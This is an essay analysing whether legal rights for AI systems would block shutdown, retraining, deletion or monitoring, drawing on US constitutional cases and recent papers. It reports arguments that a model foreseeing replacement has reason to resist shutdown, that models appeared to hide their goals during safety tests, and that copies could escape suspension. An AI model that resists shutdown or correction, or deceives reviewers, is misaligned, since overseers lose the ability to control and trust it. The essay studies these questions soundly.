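Many opponents of AI personhood worry less about liability or religion than about losing the ability to shut AI systems down. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told the *Guardian* that "eventually giving them rights would mean we're not allowed to shut them down". *Thanks to Rights-Balancing, We Don't Need to Choose* quotes this remark and disputes it. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) quotes two similar warnings. The physicist Max Tegmark said that granting robots rights would be "the dumbest thing we have ever done in human history", and the historian Yuval Noah Harari fears successful corporations that lobby and sue with no human behind them. According to *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026), Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, also worries that rights would prevent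 shutdown.

Human beings have a right to liberty, but officials can lawfully detain some of them. If courts treated AI systems the same way, officials could probably suspend even a system with the rights of a natural person. They would find it much harder to delete the system, retrain it or constantly read its reasoning.

### The case against granting any right

*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) makes the fullest case against AI rights. Hoel is a neuroscientist, and Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Tegmark chairs the institute, which also published Brakel's article, so these warnings are less independent of one another than they look.

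In Hoel and Aguirre's view, the law recognises human beings as natural persons because each is a single, lasting subject whose experiences can be good or bad. They think the architecture of current AI systems makes consciousness unlikely. They argue that even a conscious system of this type would have the wrong kind of consciousness for natural personhood, and that the problem gets worse as AI systems work more in swarms.

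They also oppose the more limited rights of a juristic person. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, summarises the reasoning. Rights exist to free their holder from control and give it power to act. AI systems can multiply by copying, so if they could vote they would soon outvote humans. People anthropomorphise AI systems more easily than companies, and AI systems can argue for their own rights. Hoel concludes that some AI systems would use almost any right to "ratchet" towards the full rights of a natural person.

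That conclusion is the weakest step in the argument. Corporations have had money, good lawyers and two centuries to win rights, but they still cannot vote or withhold records that incriminate them. Ships gained almost no rights after courts began to treat them as persons. The corporate record is only partly reassuring, because the people behind a corporation can usually vote already and have little reason to seek a vote for it, whereas an AI system could vote only if it gained that right itself.

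Only some rights would limit human control over an AI system. A right not to be deleted clearly would, but a right to sue a customer over an unpaid bill would not stop anyone from shutting the system down.

Hoel also writes that an AI agent running a company would inherit the company's rights. But a manager uses those rights on the company's behalf and does not hold them, and Delaware's draft bill would not let the agent sue to enforce them. In a company without members, though, the difference between holding rights and using them would matter little in practice.

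Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, describes a scenario from the paper in which thousands of AI-run companies register in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or Europe. When regulators pursue one, the group files many court challenges at once, moves assets to sister companies and creates new companies to hold them. A human manager who tried this would risk prison, but an AI-run company risks only a fine or dissolution.

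This scenario is more convincing than the ratchet, but it requires only ordinary corporate rights, not rights for AI systems, so a ban on AI personhood would not prevent it. Hoel and Aguirre's main remedy is to require every company to have an identifiable human with real control over it. They admit they have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to pose as that human.

*Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) recommends building AI systems that cannot be conscious, using designs to which no theory of consciousness could apply, so that a claim to natural personhood would make no sense. That would work only if the law made consciousness a condition of natural personhood. It would not affect juristic personhood, which has never required consciousness.

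### The case for rights with an off-switch

Alexander and Simon ask what American law would do with a dangerous AI system that it already recognised as a natural person. They do not propose this status for current language models, and they take no position on whether anyone should build systems that deserve it.

One argument for allowing restrictions on AI systems that hold rights starts from a human right to government protection from AI harm, based on international treaties. American constitutional law offers less support for such a right. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the Supreme Court held that due process did not oblige officials to protect a small boy from his violent father. But the argument does not depend on this right, because American courts already treat public safety as a strong reason to restrict someone's liberty.

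They then suppose that an AI person would have a right to continuity of existence, comparable to the human right to life. It would protect the system from permanent deletion and let it keep a single identity over time. They argue that suspension does not violate this right if someone saves both the weights and the system's current state. Suspension takes away only liberty, which governments often restrict with due process. Courts that balance rights look for the least restrictive measure that works, so if suspension is enough to protect the public, deletion is hard to justify.

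Their proposed procedure has five steps:

1. A monitoring AI that is not itself a person watches for set signs of danger. AI persons also promise to report such signs in themselves.
2. If the signs appear, the monitor suspends the system immediately and preserves it.
3. A board of humans and AI persons reviews the case. An agent, whom the system chose in advance if possible, speaks for it.
4. The board restarts the system or keeps it suspended, and reviews the decision at regular intervals. The government may have to show that no new alignment method would fix the system without harming its autonomy.
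5. If the system has already done serious harm, a trial follows with a higher burden of proof. Deletion would be equivalent to a death penalty.

Alexander and Simon suggest limiting natural personhood to systems that reliably act on moral principles and keep their promises, among other criteria. Under that test, a system that nobody could align would probably have no right to resist shutdown. The test is an imperfect safeguard because a system could pass it and become dangerous later, or pass it by pretending to be well behaved. In the second case, officials might have to prove that a system they had been treating as a person was pretending.

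The weakest part of Alexander and Simon's argument is the assumption that suspension will stay temporary. They accept that permanent suspension would amount to deletion, but officials can safely restart a dangerous system only if someone finds a way to fix it, and a court cannot guarantee that anyone will. Their claim that a suspended system gives up no future opportunities is also too optimistic, since newer systems might have taken its work by the time it restarted two years later.

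Some argue that rights could make an AI system more likely to accept an off-switch. In the "off-switch game", a mathematical model, whether a system lets people switch it off depends on how much it expects to lose from being switched off. A credible guarantee that it will run again reduces that loss, so the system may lose less by accepting suspension than by resisting.

### Contracts in place of a guarantee

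Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, also want rights that reduce conflict, but doubt that humans could make such a guarantee credible. They consider future systems at least as capable as humans, with somewhat different goals. A developer whose model shares 40% of its goals would prefer to replace it with one that shares 80%. The model can foresee this, so it has a reason to resist, and its resistance gives humans a stronger reason to shut it down.

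They describe the result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose peace is worth 3 to each side. If only one attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets 0, and if both attack, each gets 1. A side that attacks gets 5 instead of 3 against a peaceful opponent and 1 instead of 0 against a hostile one. Both sides therefore attack, although both would have preferred peace.

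Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening AI systems with punishment would add little, because a system in this position already expects humans to shut it down. They also argue that a bare right against arbitrary shutdown would often fail, because humans could not credibly promise to respect it as AI systems became more capable, and because it would help one side about as much as it hurt the other.

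The proposed rights would let AI systems make contracts, own property and bring basic tort claims. A system might, for example, supply a cancer cure in exchange for computing power. Each deal is small enough for a court to enforce, and both sides gain from it. In an invented example, trade raises the value of peace to each side from 3 to 13, while attacking a peaceful opponent yields only 5.

Trade would not remove all the danger. With the same numbers, a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, so two sides that distrust each other could still fight. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their proposal leaves many ways for conflict to start. Trade also requires humans to have something to sell, though Salib and Goldstein argue that human labour could remain useful for longer than many people expect.

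A model also has little reason to value a ten-year contract if its developer can delete it tomorrow. The proposal therefore seems to require some limit on the developer's power over the model, which is close to what Bengio fears.

The proposal has a good answer to the common objection that the law cannot punish a machine. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that AI systems have no humanlike bodies or feelings for a punishment to act on, and Brakel doubts that a fine affects an AI system as it affects a person. But a system that needs money to pursue its goals has a reason to avoid losing it, as the AI managers of an A-corp do.

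Some supporters of AI rights accept that these rights would reduce safety. In *Debatable AI Persons*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel writes that even partial legal protections would "hobble" shut-off, testing, confinement and involuntary modification. The law on restraining human beings suggests that rights would hinder some of these measures much more than others.

### Suspension compared with quarantine and detention

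*Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905) is the usual authority for quarantine, although it was about a vaccine. Henning Jacobson refused a smallpox vaccination during an outbreak in Cambridge, and a court fined him $5. The Supreme Court upheld the vaccination law and added that officials could hold a traveller from an infected ship, even one who seemed healthy, until an inspection showed that the danger had passed.

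An order to suspend every copy of a model after one copy attacks a computer network resembles a quarantine. The other copies may have done nothing wrong, but they could have the same fault. Under the reasoning in *Jacobson*, officials could suspend them all while investigating.

Pretrial detention is a closer analogy to suspending a particular AI system that has apparently caused harm. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a statute that let the government hold Anthony Salerno, the alleged boss of a New York crime family, without bail before trial because it considered him dangerous. The Court emphasised that the law applied only to serious charges and gave the accused a prompt hearing with a lawyer and a chance to cross-examine witnesses. The government also had to prove the danger by clear and convincing evidence, a standard between "more likely than not" and "beyond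 a reasonable doubt".

A state can also confine someone it has not charged with a crime. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the Supreme Court again required clear and convincing evidence, this time for indefinite commitment to a mental hospital. It did not require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, partly because psychiatric diagnosis is seldom that certain. Predictions about an AI system are uncertain too, so this reasoning would help a government that wanted to suspend one for a long time.

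Danger alone does not normally justify civil commitment. In *Foucha v. Louisiana* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a state could not keep a man in a psychiatric hospital just because he was dangerous once he was no longer mentally ill. An AI system whose goals conflict with human interests is not obviously mentally ill, so a legislature would probably have to define misalignment as a condition that justifies confinement, much as Kansas defined "mental abnormality" in a sex offender law that the Court upheld in 1997.

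*Jackson v. Indiana* (1972) creates a more serious problem for Alexander and Simon. Indiana had confined Theon Jackson, a deaf man with severe mental disabilities, until he became fit to stand trial, which would probably never happen. The Supreme Court held that the state could do this only for a reasonable time, after which it had to release him or begin ordinary commitment proceedings. A court that followed *Jackson* might not let officials suspend an AI person for years merely because somebody might discover how to fix it, and officials would need to keep proving that it was dangerous.

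These cases suggest that Bengio's warning is too strong if it refers to suspension. If AI systems had the rights of natural persons, the government could still suspend them in an emergency, but it would have to justify the suspension soon afterwards and eventually restart some systems it was still worried about.

### Retraining compared with forced medication

The law protects a person's mind more strictly than their freedom of movement. In *Washington v. Harper* (1990), the Supreme Court let a prison give antipsychotic drugs to a prisoner, Walter Harper, over his objection if he had a serious mental illness and was dangerous to himself or others, and if the treatment was in his medical interest. A panel of prison staff could make the decision without a judge's approval, as long as none of its members was treating him at the time.

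The test is stricter if the person is not dangerous. Charles Sell, a dentist accused of fraud, was mentally unfit for trial, and prosecutors wanted to medicate him so they could try him. In *Sell v. United States* (2003), the Supreme Court said the treatment must be medically appropriate, serve an important government interest, be substantially likely to work without making the trial unfair, and be necessary because less intrusive methods would probably fail.

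An order to retrain a model that attacks computers resembles *Harper*, while an order to make a harmless model more obedient has to meet something like the stricter test in *Sell*. Even for the dangerous model, the comparison is imperfect, because doctors can judge whether a drug makes a patient healthier, but a retrained model may approve of its new goals only because of the retraining. Its approval is therefore poor evidence that the change was in its interest.

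Alexander and Simon compare retraining to psychiatric treatment and want courts to examine it very closely. But the right to continuity of existence they propose includes keeping an identity with "both integrity and autonomy", and they list freedom of thought among the rights that take precedence over others. Retraining a system to change its goals could violate both rights. The right to continuity would then allow a system to be suspended but could prevent the retraining needed to end the suspension.

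A developer can store the original AI system and retrain a copy, an option that doctors do not have with a human patient. But if the copy is a new person, the original remains suspended, and if the copy is the same person, two versions with different goals have a claim to one identity.

### Monitoring compared with searches

Developers can currently record what their models do and read much of their written reasoning. If a model were a natural person, its reasoning would look more like a diary or even private thought, and the government would have to satisfy the Fourth Amendment to read it.

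In *Samson v. California* (2006), the Supreme Court allowed officials to search a man on parole without a warrant or any particular suspicion. He had agreed to such searches as a condition of leaving prison. A government could probably impose similar monitoring on an AI person that it restarted after a serious crime. Monitoring every AI person, including those that had done nothing wrong, would need a broader justification.

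In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court upheld federal rules that required railroads to test crews for drugs and alcohol after serious accidents, because an impaired worker could kill many people before anyone noticed a problem. A court could apply the same reasoning to monitoring AI systems that control dangerous equipment. But the tests in *Skinner* were limited and followed particular events, while AI monitoring might be continuous.

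The Court also treated the railroads' tests as government searches because federal rules required or encouraged them. A law requiring developers to monitor their models carefully could therefore be open to challenge, since monitoring under a government mandate would probably have to satisfy the Fourth Amendment. Developers that monitored their models by choice would not have to meet that requirement.

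Alexander and Simon's plan for self-reporting raises a Fifth Amendment problem. Unlike a corporation, a natural person can usually refuse to give testimony that could help convict them. A mandatory report of dangerous behaviour might count as such testimony. The government could solve this by promising not to use the report in a criminal trial, though that would make some prosecutions harder.

Monitoring also depends on whether people can understand an AI system's reasoning. Markovic reports that some developers are training models to reason in forms that are harder for people to read, and Hoel and Aguirre want to ban this. Such a ban would be an ordinary safety rule for a product, but applied to a natural person it would amount to ordering them to think in a language the government can read, and American law has never imposed anything like that on human beings.

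### Copies, speed and hearings

The human cases assume that one body contains one person. If 10,000 copies of a model are running, a judge would have to decide whether they are one person or 10,000, and whether each copy should have its own agent and hearing. Separate hearings could make a mass suspension unworkable. But a defect in one copy's weights is very good evidence about every copy that shares them, so a court could reasonably decide such a case in one hearing, even though the law does not let officials detain someone because their identical twin is dangerous.

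Copying also makes it easier for an AI system to escape. When police arrest a defendant such as Salerno, they know he is in custody, but officials who suspend an AI system may not know whether another copy is running elsewhere.

An AI system could do great damage while a judge read the application, which is a reason to suspend it first. If suspension is painless and brief, a mistaken suspension also harms the system less than a wrongful arrest harms a human being. But an automatic monitor could make thousands of mistakes in a single morning, and the board would have to review every one. A legislature would need to fund enough reviewers to make prompt hearings possible.

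The hearing may be unreliable. Human detainees can mislead a court too, but judges have long experience with human liars. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which models appeared to hide their real goals during safety tests. A system could behave well for the board's experts and return to its earlier behavior after release. Alexander and Simon's version of the hearing reduces this risk by keeping the system suspended while its agent speaks for it, but then the system cannot answer new evidence or instruct its agent. The agent might also be an AI system with the same weights, and the AI persons on the board might have an interest in weakening the rules. Excluding AI persons from the board would be safer, but it would remove one reason for AI systems to trust the process.

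### The developer's own switch

An AI system's due-process or speech rights would not bind its developer, so a right against the developer would normally have to come from a statute or private law. For example, a legislature could forbid developers from deleting certain models and decide who may sue if they do.

A contract could also create a duty, but only if the system had the capacity to enforce it or a human could do so on its behalf. Alexander and Simon note that Anthropic has committed to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. A model cannot currently sue to enforce that commitment.

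Natural personhood could abruptly limit a developer's control over an AI system, because the Thirteenth Amendment's ban on slavery binds private owners as well as governments. In 2012 a federal judge dismissed a claim that SeaWorld was enslaving five orcas, reasoning that the amendment protects only human beings. If a court extended the amendment to an AI system, the developer could no longer own the system and would lose the legal basis for deleting it, retraining it or making it work.

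If a statute recognised AI systems as natural persons, developers might even need permission to suspend them. Someone who locks up another person without legal authority can be liable for false imprisonment, though the law allows some emergency action to prevent harm. The developer will often be the first to notice a dangerous fault and the only one able to stop the system quickly. The statute would therefore need to give developers an express power to suspend AI systems in an emergency and require them to report it to the authorities afterwards.

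### Revocable rights

Dissolving a company ends its power to do business, but it does not stop the software that ran it. Officials would still need a separate order to the developer or operator, who could raise its own constitutional objections. Dissolution therefore only partly solves the off-switch problem, though Alexander and Simon think juristic personhood raises no such problem because a government can dissolve any corporation it has created.

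If a legislature let AI systems make contracts and the results were bad, it could repeal the law for future contracts, but it would probably have to respect property the systems already owned. Brakel describes the "thin" personhood of corporations as excluding free speech, but American corporations have that right. A legislature that gave AI systems the status of corporations might therefore give them more rights than it intended, unless it also kept the constitutional questions open.

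Natural personhood would be much harder to revoke. Its supporters regard it as a fact the state recognises, so a legislature could not withdraw it simply because it had become inconvenient. AI systems seem unlikely to receive it soon. Brakel cites a June 2026 poll in which 77% of registered voters said humans should always treat AI as a tool under their control, while 11% thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for rights or personhood.

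The effects in the table assume that a court or legislature has recognised that the AI system itself holds the right. No court has ruled on any of these effects, so they are predictions based on the human and corporate cases.

| Right | Holder | Suspension | Modification | Deletion | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making and enforcing contracts | Juristic person | Still possible | Still possible, but may breach a contract | Still possible, but may breach a contract | Little effect |
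| Owning property, including its own weights | Juristic person | Government owes a hearing, which can come later in an emergency | Needs the system's consent or a lawful order | Hearing first; compensation unsettled | Government may need a warrant for private records |
| Free speech | Juristic or natural person | Little effect if the order targets conduct | Serious obstacle if the order targets views | Little effect if the order targets conduct | May support a challenge to rules on readable reasoning |
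| Liberty | Natural person | Allowed with proof of danger and regular review | Usually needs a hearing first | Needs much more than proof of danger | Allowed more easily after a crime |
| Continuity of existence | Natural person | Allowed while it is reversible | Hard to justify if it changes the system's identity | Very hard to justify, except perhaps after a trial | Little effect |
| Privacy and freedom of thought | Natural person | Little effect | Very hard to justify if it changes goals | Little separate effect | Continuous government monitoring needs a strong safety reason |
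| Freedom from being owned | Natural person | Developer needs legal authority | Developer needs consent or legal authority | Developer cannot delete the system as its property | Developer may need consent or legal authority |
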